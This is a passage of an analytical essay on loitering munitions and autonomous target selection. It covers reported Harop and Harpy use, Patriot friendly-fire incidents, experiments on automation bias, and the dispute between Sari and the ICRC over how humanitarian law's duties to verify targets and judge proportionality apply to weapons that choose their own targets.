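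One reported tactic would have made target selection easier for a person or a machine. Azerbaijan is said to have converted old Antonov-2 biplanes to fly by remote control and sent them towards Armenian air defences. When the radars tracked the biplanes, Harops attacked the radars. A weather radar does not start tracking an intruder, so this response helps to distinguish air-defence radars from similar civilian ones. The tactic also reduced the time a munition had to spend searching. But an attacker gets the full benefit only if a person or software checks that the signal began in response to the biplane.

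India used Harops in its conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, when it attacked military installations in cities including Karachi, Lahore and Rawalpindi. Pakistan said that it had shot down most of the drones, and its security sources put the total at 77 by 9 May. IAI describes the Harop as a weapon whose operator picks the target on video, so a Harop hitting a house is not evidence that a machine chose the house. A drone shot down over a city may also cause harm in a place that neither an operator nor a machine selected.

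Ukraine has produced better physical evidence, a readable computer from the Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. But by Ukraine's account, the drone hit a building before reaching its target, so in the terms used for the missiles, it was a stray whose destination was known.

Reports of drone strikes from Iran or Sudan also need to be checked for whether the drone selected its own target. A drone that flies to coordinates people entered before launch has not done so, even if they chose the coordinates badly.

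None of these accounts confirms that a loitering munition, acting alone, selected the wrong object and attacked it.

### Why the choice leaves so little evidence

When a loitering munition explodes, it destroys the best record of how it selected its target. The image or signal that produced the match, the confidence score and the software version may all exist only on board. If the weapon had a working link, some of this data may have reached its crew. If it was searching alone because jamming had cut the link, none did. States keep their logs secret, but there may be no log at all for these unlinked strikes, which matter most here. The crew may not even know what the weapon hit until someone can inspect the site, which is usually in enemy hands.

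Wreckage can identify the model of a munition, but often does not show whether a person or the software picked the target. A Mini Harpy, for example, does the same damage either way. The Zaporizhzhia drone was an exception because its computer could be read, which an army could prevent by encrypting it. Sometimes wreckage does not show who used the weapon either. A photograph posted in 2020 showed parts of a Polish-made Warmate munition in Libya. Its maker confirmed the identification, but which force had operated it remained unknown.

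Published video is a skewed sample of strikes. During the 2020 war, Azerbaijan's defence ministry posted footage of drone strikes every day, and big screens in Baku showed it, but an army has no reason to publish its mistakes. A munition that sends back pictures also has a working link, so the strikes with the best footage tend to be those in which an operator could have been steering the munition. Published video is therefore least likely to include strikes that depended on the machine alone.

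Even a willing government can take decades to explain a strike. When Britain investigated the loss of its own ship Atlantic Conveyor, it had dozens of witnesses, the type of missile was known, and nobody disputed who had fired it. Yet a secret British briefing written a week after the loss placed a frigate between Hermes and the missiles, where witnesses say it never was. The inquiry's report included the order to turn Atlantic Conveyor, but Brooks, writing nearly forty years later, found no historian who had noticed it. The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict* still lists a file of witness statements from the inquiry as closed.

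Both sides in a war also have reasons to misdescribe what happened. The victims may call a drone autonomous because that makes the attack sound more sinister. The attackers may insist that a person was in control, because a machine's mistake raises doubts about every other weapon of the same type. Or they may blame the machine to protect the person.

### What the lack of confirmed cases means

How much the absence of confirmed cases tells us depends on how likely a weapon's wrong choice of target is to be publicly confirmed. Suppose each wrong choice has a probability q of becoming a confirmed public case, independently of the others. If N of them have happened, the chance that none is confirmed is (1 − q)ᴺ. If q is 50%, the chance that five wrong choices would all go unconfirmed is only 3%, so the absence of cases would be reassuring. If q is 1%, the chance that even fifty would all go unconfirmed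 is 61%.

The missile strikes suggest that q is low in war, because each came to light in unusual circumstances, where somebody with access to the evidence had a reason to explain the strike in public. Atlantic Conveyor belonged to a country that held an inquiry, the Jag Vivek was a foreign merchant ship in peacetime, Sofia was the capital of a state whose support NATO wanted, and the Patriot battery was on the same side as the pilot. If a HARM had destroyed a civilian radar deep inside Yugoslavia, Yugoslav officials would surely have protested, but they could not have shown what the pilot had fired at or what the missile had done afterwards. A Harpy's victims would be in a worse position, since there might be no specific intended target to compare with the one it hit.

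The lack of documented wrong strikes may also mean that armed forces have seldom let these weapons choose their own targets. Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether anyone has used even the Harpy in its autonomous mode in the field. Without the number of such missions, no one can calculate an error rate from the number of confirmed errors, and a count of zero is not evidence that the weapons are accurate or that many wrong strikes have gone unreported.

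The missile cases do not give a rate of wrong strikes either, because nobody has collected the ordinary launches for comparison. They do show that a searching weapon can select a target its operator did not intend. In Brooks's reconstruction, two Exocets searched for about half a minute and selected a ship their pilots had not aimed at, and a Harpy can search for hours.

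## Does an operator who can approve or cancel prevent errors?

When the Exocet missiles turned towards Atlantic Conveyor, nobody could look at the ship they had found and call them off. Makers of loitering munitions usually provide that safeguard by having an operator approve the attack. Some weapons, perhaps including the Harop, have only a weaker safeguard and attack unless a person cancels in time.

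How well an operator prevents errors depends on how many of the machine's mistakes they catch. In the earlier example of a 100 km² valley, a weapon that accepts 90% of real radars and 2% of lookalikes attacks the wrong object in 39% of missions when it works alone. A careful operator who checks each candidate and rejects 90% of the lookalikes and 10% of the real radars reduces wrong attacks to 6% of missions. Right attacks rise from 57% to 77% because the weapon less often attacks a lookalike before it reaches the radar. A brochure could describe a careless operator's role in the same words, but one who approves every real radar and 90% of the lookalikes reduces wrong attacks only to 37%.

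### What the operator needs

To catch a mistake, the operator needs information that the software did not use or could not interpret. If a lorry looks like a radar truck from the north and the operator sees only that view, the operator and the software may both misidentify it. If the screen shows only "air-defence radar" and a confidence score, the operator can do little except accept the software's answer. The Mini Harpy's camera is more useful because it can show the operator things that the radio receiver can't detect.

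The operator also needs time to check the target and must understand the software well enough to know when it tends to fail. An operator who doesn't know that the detector makes more errors in snow has no reason to doubt it on a snowy day.

Finally, the operator must be free to refuse. Commanders can take that freedom away even if the cancel button still works, for instance by treating each refusal as a lost target that the operator has to explain. In practice, operators need these conditions to do whatever the law requires of them.

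### The British Tornado

The best evidence on how such checks fail comes from Patriot, an American air-defence system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Like an operator who can approve or cancel a loitering munition's attack, a Patriot crew decides whether to act on software's classification of an object. Patriot's mistakes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq are unusually well documented because the victims were on the same side as the crews.

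Before dawn on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry. The software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight path. Its criteria were broad enough to cover the many types available worldwide, and a descending jet also met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

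The crew had little information they could use to correct the software. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the air traffic. Their equipment also lacked the codes for an IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault as well, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The lack of an IFF reply from the Tornado seemed to confirm the software's label, but this fault was probably the cause.

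The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. Waiting would also have put their own lives at risk if the software had been right.

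According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, and its officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot system, its crew or its rules. A better transponder would have saved this aircraft, but another aircraft whose transponder lost power would still have faced the same broad criteria and a crew with the same training.

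### The Navy F/A-18

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where there are many more aircraft to mistake for missiles. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, warned about relying on the automatic mode in a paper written in 1992.

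After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

In early April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew towards the false track and began to search with its own seeker. It found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

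The officer had approved an attack without meaning to, because he or she either did not know or had forgotten what the order would do in that mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and thinks the board judged with hindsight.

Having more people in the chain did not prevent the error. According to The Washington Post's *Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. If they were all relying on the same false track, their agreement did little to confirm that the jet was a missile.

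The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight certain successes and one probable one. Coalition aircraft meanwhile flew about 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken shoot-downs were 18% of Patriot's eleven engagements, even though they amounted to only about one for every 20,000 sorties. Friendly aircraft were so much more common than enemy missiles that even very rare mistakes made up a large share of the attacks, as with the lorries in the valley.

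The board called for more operator involvement and control. Hawley also wants operators to question the system, but doubts that anyone can supervise an automatic weapon reliably for long. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People lose concentration during long uneventful periods, and then need time to work out what is going on when something happens. Hawley recommends longer training built around difficult cases, but admits he is no longer sure what training would be adequate.

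In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) blames Patriot's development process, in which soldiers tried the system only near the end, when changes to its design had become too expensive. Before the shootdowns, tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the fault or covered it in training. On this account, even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the system. That seems right for the Tornado. It is less clear for the F/A-18, because an officer who remembered which mode the system was in could have given a different order.

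### How often do people accept a wrong suggestion?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion more than its accuracy warrants. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a suggestion, described as coming from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the suggestions were wrong.

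People who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with moderate knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Some familiarity with AI may therefore make an operator more likely to defer to it. However, these percentages don't measure errors, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) come closer to measuring error. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer from the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

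The cadets' figure is encouraging, since an operator who accepts only one wrong suggestion in twelve is about as good as the careful operator in the valley. Training may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish that. The cadets were already much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians, which is barely better than guessing between two answers. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but not for the three years between the two surveys, during which AI became far more familiar.

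Real operators may do worse than the cadets because each participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. An operator whose screen already shows a box around a truck, labelled as a radar, never forms that first opinion. The advice was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. If that holds for weapons, operators will catch a smaller share of the recognition software's mistakes as it becomes more accurate.

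Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The experimenters had made both kinds of adviser equally accurate, so the cadets were responding to a reputation unrelated to its accuracy. This makes the result more worrying than the paper suggests, since the paper treats the difference as well-placed trust. Patriot's crews had also learned to trust a system because of its reputation.

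Procedures, as well as bias, can lead an operator to check too little. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures can instruct personnel to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. The person who approves a strike may then be alert and still approve it too readily, because they are following orders.

### One operator and sixteen munitions

The number of weapons one person supervises also affects the time available for each decision. *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions* (Carretta, Warfield and Patzek, 2009) describes a test of this at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, using a simulation based on LOCAAS, the cancelled American munition with a laser radar. Twelve men who worked at an Air Force base each managed 4, 8 or 16 munitions, with nine trials for every combination of number and control mode.

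Under manual control, the participant assigned munitions to targets and authorised each attack separately. Under cooperative control, a person still authorised the attacks, but software coordinated the flights so that the munitions would strike at nearly the same time.

| Munitions | Control | Targets hit per trial | Planning time (seconds) | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Manual | 3.3 | 39 | 29 |
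| 4 | Cooperative | 3.3 | 22 | 14 |
| 8 | Manual | 6.6 | 61 | 39 |
| 8 | Cooperative | 6.7 | 36 | 15 |
| 16 | Manual | 12.5 | 105 | 51 |
| 16 | Cooperative | 12.3 | 70 | 21 |

Participants hit about as many targets in both modes, but with manual control they took longer to plan and found the task harder. They made only two false alarms in the whole study, against roughly 4,800 hits, which was too few for Carretta and colleagues to compare the modes on false alarms. Participants also had photographs of the potential targets on a poster beside the screen, and the paper does not report how many convincing lookalikes they faced, so the low count does not show that a person can safely approve attacks by sixteen munitions at once.

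Under manual control, participants spent about ten seconds planning for each munition when they had four, and under seven seconds when they had sixteen. Cooperative control cut planning time to between four and six seconds per munition. Software that handles the flying could give an operator more time to study each target, but only if the army does not assign the operator more munitions instead.

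### What the makers promise

Bode and Watts looked for the same problem in weapons that armies have bought. They combined their catalogue of 24 munitions, which at least 16 states have acquired, with case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They concentrated on how much control people have over where and when an attack happens, and how well an operator can supervise the decision. They gave less attention to technical controls because public sources reveal little about the weapons' real capabilities or the rules for using them.

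Bode and Watts argue that automation has already reduced the quality of human control over these munitions and may have made it "more nominal than meaningful", even though makers advertise most of them with operator approval, a two-way link and a way to call off the attack. They reason that when a weapon can travel further and search for longer, it is harder to foresee where, when and against whom it will use force. An operator who can still cancel the attack may know little more than what the weapon's sensors show.

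The promise of operator approval comes from advertising, and the conclusion that control is weakened is inferred from what the weapons can do. Neither is based on observing operators make decisions. A brochure may show that a weapon has an approve button, but not how long operators usually take to decide, how often they refuse or what happens to them afterwards. Bode and Watts acknowledge this gap and ask states to publish more, including details of operators' training. The Patriot inquiries make their argument plausible, but they were held because allied aircrew had died, and no comparable record exists for a loitering munition.

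### When the person is the one who is wrong

One argument for trusting the machine more is that people sometimes overrule it when it is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example, because the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Ding puts more of the blame on the software. On one account, Aegis had given the airliner's old track number to a Navy aircraft that was landing elsewhere, which would explain why several crew members thought the airliner was descending. If so, Aegis had the correct information but presented it in a way that could easily mislead the crew.

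People still make such mistakes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss to many problems, some of them systemic.

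Operators can also reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did so in 44% of trials. That rate would be a serious military problem, but it is probably misleading because the trials counted seem to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The paper counts 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 one would expect from 236 cadets with five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions.

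A machine has the clear advantage of applying the same threshold in the ninth hour as in the first, while a person gets tired, frightened or bored. But it also repeats its mistakes consistently, so its consistency is most useful when the threshold is good and the conditions match those of the tests.

Speed is a stronger argument in some settings than in others. Despite his doubts, Hawley accepts that defence against a mass of incoming ballistic missiles needs a high level of automation, because people could not keep up. A munition searching a valley can usually circle once more while someone looks at the picture. If the radar escapes in the meantime, the army loses a chance to strike it, which is much less serious than letting through a missile that could hit a city. A radar that transmits only briefly is an exception, because it may be gone before the operator answers.

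### When jamming cuts the link

Operator approval requires the weapon to send a picture and the operator to send back an answer, so an enemy can prevent approval by jamming either transmission. Partial jamming may be worse in one respect, because the operator can still approve a strike after seeing a blurred or late picture. A munition flying at the Harpy's top speed covers about 100 m during a two-second delay.

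An army has to decide before launch what the weapon will do if the link fails. The weapon can ditch. It can finish an attack on an object the operator has already chosen, but this doesn't help if the enemy jams the whole area and the link fails before the operator can choose. The third option is to let the weapon select any object in the target class without the operator's approval, which is target-class autonomy.

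Letting weapons select targets without a link has a clear military attraction. Suppose jamming cuts the link before the search begins in 60% of missions, and the careful operator handles the rest. If weapons without a link must not attack, the army hits the right target in 31% of missions and the wrong one in 2%. If they may attack without approval, those figures rise to 65% and 26%. The army benefits from the extra correct hits, but much of the harm from the extra mistakes falls on people near the lookalikes.

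The change may also need only a different setting, with no new equipment. An army could keep the link working by other means, such as relaying the signal through a second drone or trailing an optical fibre, though these add cost or limit the range. Or it could stop relying on a link, as Russia may have done with the drones whose wrecks had no antennas for remote control.

Some military researchers think that approval of individual actions is the wrong goal. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that demands for human control assume a kind of micromanagement that becomes impractical as machines grow more autonomous. They would have commanders state their intent and the risk they accept, then let machines act within those limits, as officers already do with trusted subordinates. But unlike a human subordinate, a Harpy cannot work out that its commander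 would not want it to attack a radar with a school bus beside it. Hepworth and colleagues also judge that several principles of this style of command apply to machines only in part.

Jamming also lets the enemy affect how often a person approves an attack. A munition that waits for approval on a test range may choose most of its own targets in a war, where jamming can cut its link to the operator. To judge a government's assurance that an operator approves every strike, one has to know what its munitions do when they lose that link.

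## Who must verify the target, and when?

An army has legal duties towards the people under a munition's flight path even if it may lose contact with the munition. International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, limits attacks through three main principles. Distinction means attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the practical steps attackers must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a suitable weapon and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

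The duty to verify is one of these precautions. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, places this duty on the people who plan an attack or decide to carry it out. They must take every feasible step to check that each target is a military objective and does not have special protection of the kind hospitals have. The same duty exists in customary law, so it also binds states that never joined the treaty.

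An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and its destruction would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account. Sari notes that the conference that drafted the protocol rejected a version requiring attackers to "ensure" they had identified the target correctly, because it was unrealistic. An attacker who checks properly can therefore be wrong without breaching the duty to verify.

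Under the British military manual, the duty to verify the target falls on anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. A crew that decides whether or where to launch a Harpy would therefore have this duty.

An operator who picks out the truck beside the barn can check it before attacking. With target-class autonomy, nobody has seen the truck at launch. Sari and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law, disagree about what the duty to verify then requires.

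### Why launch may be too early

Sari divides verification into four tasks. Attackers gather information about the object and its surroundings. They judge how reliable that information is, since a report may be old or the enemy may have planted it. They decide whether such an object is a military objective (legal characterization). Finally, they confirm that the object they are about to hit is the one they may attack (individuation).

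The argument depends mainly on the difference between verifying a type of target and verifying a particular object. People can establish that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether a sensor has just detected a launcher or, in an example from the Lieber Institute essay, an ice-cream van. Sari finds this concern with the particular object in the treaty's wording, national manuals and court decisions. The court decision closest to the situation of a searching weapon concerns Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general. The appeal judges did not accept that attacks were lawful because of the character of the zones they fell in, and considered whom the attackers had targeted in specific incidents.

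From there the argument is short:

1. The duty to verify concerns the particular object that the weapon will hit.
2. Under target-class autonomy, nobody has picked out that object at launch.
3. People therefore cannot complete verification at launch, however carefully they have approved the class.
4. If nobody intervenes later, only the weapon can complete it.

Sari sees nothing in Article 57 that forbids this, because it specifies who bears the duty but not which tools they may use to fulfil it. Other things being equal, people must still do the checking if they feasibly can and would be more reliable than the machine. But if waiting for them would destroy most of the military advantage, Sari would let the weapon do all four tasks, provided it is accurate enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

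States disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Britain gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that the target be more likely lawful than not, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Sari thinks no fixed level can be right, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake.

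None of these standards translates directly into a weapon's confidence threshold, because whether a match is good enough to verify a target depends partly on what people knew before launch. In the 100 km² valley, the search model produced a correct attack in 57% of missions and a wrong one in 39%, so when the munition attacks, the chance that it has found the radar is about 59%. That just passes the Norwegian test but would hardly count as reasonable certainty. If the crew thinks there is only an even chance that the valley holds a radar, the figure falls to 36%, and the same weapon with the same settings fails the Norwegian test as well.

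### How the work divides

People complete the legal characterization of the Harpy's targets before launch, and the weapon then does much of the remaining targeting work. Sari compares the Harpy with the SPICE-250, a precision-guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that learns to recognise types of target by camera. An operator normally assigns each bomb a particular target, but Sari imagines one that searches an area for two classes of target, mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns.

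| Part of verification | Operator selection | Harpy | SPICE-250 sent to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People | People before launch, then the weapon | People before launch, then the weapon |
| Judging reliability | People | Weapon, at a threshold people set | Weapon, at a threshold people set |
| Legal characterization | People | People, before launch | People, before launch |
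| Individuation | People | Weapon, by radar signal | Weapon, by learned appearance |

The last row leaves out a large difference in difficulty. The bomb would have to rely on proxies such as shape and keep track of the chosen vehicle until impact. Sari adds that if the bomb's software kept adjusting what it accepted as a target, it would become harder to distinguish applying people's legal characterization from changing it.

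The Harpy also relies on people to complete individuation. A signal doesn't reveal who owns the radar, so the weapon depends on their assumption that every radar of that type in the area is hostile. They have judged all the possible targets at once, which is what the ICRC thinks the law requires.

### Judging every possible strike in advance

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper first published in October 2025, argues that because states and armed groups are abstract entities, the law of war can work only through human decisions. People may leave technical tasks to machines, but they must determine for themselves whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment.

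The paper also argues that these determinations depend too much on context to reduce to a formula. If soldiers requisition a civilian vehicle to reach the front, it is a military objective only while they are using it. A target profile that describes the vehicle's shape cannot show whether they are. Tanks and military radars are easier to assess because they are military objectives "by nature" and their status changes much less.

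In the ICRC's view, if people must make the legal judgements and nobody intervenes after activation, people must make those judgements at activation. The ICRC therefore treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon. It compares this with the law on landmines, under which several rules that usually govern attacks apply when someone lays the mine.

The user of a searching weapon must be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. The user must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is a broader judgment than the one an operator must make about a single chosen truck.

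This is a demanding test. In the ICRC's example, an attack is indiscriminate if the user sends a weapon after a type of troop carrier in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or launches it without knowing what else might trigger it. An attack in the valley with fifty lorries would clearly fail. A Harpy hunting air-defence radars in an empty desert might pass, because that class of target is stable and there is little else to hit. The ICRC's proposed treaty limits on targets, areas and search times are meant to create conditions in which a user could honestly make such a judgement.

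### Can anyone verify an object that nobody has found?

Sari disputes the ICRC's division between technical and legal work. When a Harpy compares a signal with its library, it gathers information and assesses how reliable the match is, and both are part of the duty in Article 57. If a machine may do this, it is already doing some of the verification.

The ICRC's paper partly answers this question by also requiring people to assess whether the machine's processes "are sufficient for the attack to comply" with the law. On that reading, people need not repeat the machine's work, but they must decide whether it is good enough for this mission. Sari's position is similar, since it requires a level of confidence that a reasonable commander would accept.

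The objection from individuation is more fundamental, because at launch there is no particular object to classify. If people must make every legal determination before launch, and they cannot classify the target until later, then no weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, since it would prohibit only certain autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

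This is a strong argument against the claim that people can finish verification at launch, but a weaker one against the claim that they can settle the legal question by then. Suppose a navy knows that the only ships in a closed stretch of sea are enemy warships. Before launch, its officers can judge that any ship the weapon finds there will be a military objective, without knowing which one it will find. The weapon still has to find a ship, but the officers have already settled the legal question.

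But such knowledge is rare, and it can be wrong without anyone noticing, as it was when a US Navy Harpoon missile hit the Jag Vivek.

Sari also accuses the ICRC of inconsistency. The ICRC's paper says that attackers must keep collecting information during an attack as far as feasible, and that advance instructions alone are not a sufficient precaution. It quotes a warning by legal scholars that classifying objects in advance would "negate the obligation to continually validate" a target. If the attack begins at activation, the target must still be validated afterwards, and in a weapon that selects targets alone, only the machine can do that.

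But Sari's account of the warning omits an exception. The ICRC qualifies the warning with "except to some extent" for objects that are military by nature, which include military radars, so the objection is weaker for a Harpy than for a munition that searches for requisitioned trucks. The ICRC also wants a person to supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it where feasible, and that person could do the continuing checks. The objection is strongest when the munition has no link to an operator, because nobody can then do those checks.

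In its August 2026 comments on the UN expert group's draft report, the ICRC (2026) kept to the same test, supporting a prohibition on using these weapons where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The June draft by the group's chair had left the dispute open by calling for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean either that a person must carry out the assessment or only that a person must answer for it.

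### Why proportionality is harder to delegate

Proportionality raises the same question of timing. Sari argues that nobody can compare the harm and the advantage of an attack until a particular target exists, so the assessment cannot be complete before the weapon selects one. Sari quotes the lawyer Daniele Amoroso, who thinks planners can settle proportionality in advance only for autonomous weapons "without loitering capabilities". The ICRC again requires the user to assess all possible strikes before launch.

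A machine is also much less suited to assessing proportionality than to recognising targets. An object either is an air-defence radar or is not, so engineers can test recognition software on thousands of objects and count its mistakes. Proportionality requires comparing civilian harm with military gain, which have no common unit. Two careful commanders with the same facts may disagree about what is excessive, so developers have no agreed set of correct answers for training or testing the software.

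The facts are also hard for a weapon to obtain. Destroying a radar may be very valuable an hour before friendly aircraft cross the valley, and worth much less once commanders have cancelled the raid. The radar itself hasn't changed, so no sensor pointed at it could detect the difference. The ICRC also counts reasonably foreseeable indirect harm, which might include patients losing treatment because a strike has cut a clinic's power.

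People can settle some of this before launch. The ICRC discusses the use of loitering weapons that search for radars as part of a larger attack on an enemy's air-defence system, and accepts that the user may judge the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. This makes the advantage more predictable, but the harm still depends on where each radar is and who is near it.

Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply, and thinks current AI systems cannot make that judgement. A more capable system could probably estimate casualties better, but its developers would still need a way to show that its judgements about what was excessive were correct, and more computing power does not provide one.

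### A radar beside a clinic

Suppose operators launch a Harpy at noon against air-defence radars in a valley. Their map shows a clinic two kilometres from the last known radar site. At two o'clock, the radar's crew parks it beside the clinic and switches it on. The Harpy, which has no link to its operators, detects the signal and registers a good match.

Verification has succeeded. The information is current, the match is reliable, and the weapon has found a real member of a lawful class. In the search model, the strike would be a right attack. But a 32 kg warhead is about to explode next to patients and staff, and the harm may now be excessive. The radar's crew may have broken the law by moving it there, but under Article 51(8) of the same protocol, the attackers still have their duties to civilians.

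Under the ICRC's approach, the main question is what the Harpy's crew could reasonably have foreseen at noon. Air-defence crews move their radars to survive, and the clinic was on the map, so the Harpy's crew should have foreseen a possible strike on a radar beside the clinic. Unless they judged such a strike proportionate, they should have drawn a smaller search area or used another weapon. If medics had instead put up a tent without warning at one o'clock, the launch might have been lawful, even though the patients would have been in just as much danger.

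On Sari's approach, proportionality must be assessed when the Harpy finds the radar. The Harpy cannot make that assessment or refer it to a person, and it has no data about the clinic. Sari insists that people remain bound by duties that arise only after launch. Read strictly, this approach restricts use of the Harpy more than the ICRC's does, because the crew could not rely on what was foreseeable at noon.

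Sari does not call the Harpy unlawful. One way to avoid that conclusion is to let crews launch it only where they are confident that no civilians will be near any radar. But this requires them to judge every possible strike before launch, so for a weapon as simple as the Harpy, Sari's approach seems to need something very like the ICRC's.

Governments can now use fictional cases to practise handling such problems. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (2026), written by Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes missions on land, at sea and in the air. It deliberately gives no legal conclusions. Users add their own weapons and rules, then change conditions such as the quality of intelligence or the number of civilians nearby.

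The case closest to the clinic is AIR-301, an attack on air defences in a crowded city. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether the weapon can recognise specially protected objects and break off if it detects one, and what protects civilians if contact is lost. They also ask what would keep the proportionality assessment valid "immediately prior to each strike". This wording draws on both sides of the dispute because it implies that someone has already made the assessment, but that it should still be valid just before the weapon strikes.

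### Three ways to comply after launch

Sari describes three ways to deal with duties that remain after launch. The weapon can return the decision to a person, make the judgement itself, or break off the attack when it cannot make a judgement.

Returning the decision to the operator would probably save the clinic. A Mini Harpy's camera might show the clinic to the operator. Even a weapon without a camera could transmit the radar's estimated position, and the operator could check an up-to-date map to see what stood next to it. Sari calls this option "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the attack. That criticism seems too strong for a munition designed to wait, although jamming can make the option impossible.

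In the ICRC's view, the rules on precautions may require an attacker to choose another feasible weapon if it would let a person intervene and reduce the harm to civilians. On this view, an army that sends a weapon it cannot contact is not excused by its inability to stop it.

To make the judgement itself, the weapon would have to recognise the clinic, estimate who was inside and weigh the danger to them against the value of the radar that afternoon. Commanders could simplify the task by writing rules in advance, such as permission to attack a radar beside an empty shed but not beside an occupied building. People would then do the weighing, and the weapon would only have to recognise which rule applied. Such rules might work for sheds and houses, but they would fail in any situation the commanders had not thought of.

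Breaking off requires less of the software, because the weapon only has to detect that a strike might harm civilians and then leave. But it must then abandon many lawful attacks. Sari points out that even a risk to civilian property calls for a proportionality assessment, so the weapon would have to spare a radar beside a barn as well as one beside a clinic. In farmland it might rarely attack anything, and an enemy who learned the rule could protect a radar by parking a civilian car next to it.

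The rule should also protect many civilian lorries, because they are often near houses and people. Suppose the valley's only radar is beside the clinic, so the munition does not attack it and keeps searching. In the search model, if the rule did not protect lorries, the munition would hit one in 63% of missions, as it would if the valley held no radar. If the rule prevents four out of five of the attacks that the munition would otherwise make on the lorries it meets, the chance of hitting one falls to 18%.

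All this depends on a sensor that can detect signs of civilians. A Harpy that compares only radio signals could at best refuse to attack radars in places, such as clinics, that people had marked on a map before launch. That would not protect a tent that medics put up after the map was marked.

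## Who is responsible when no person chose the object?

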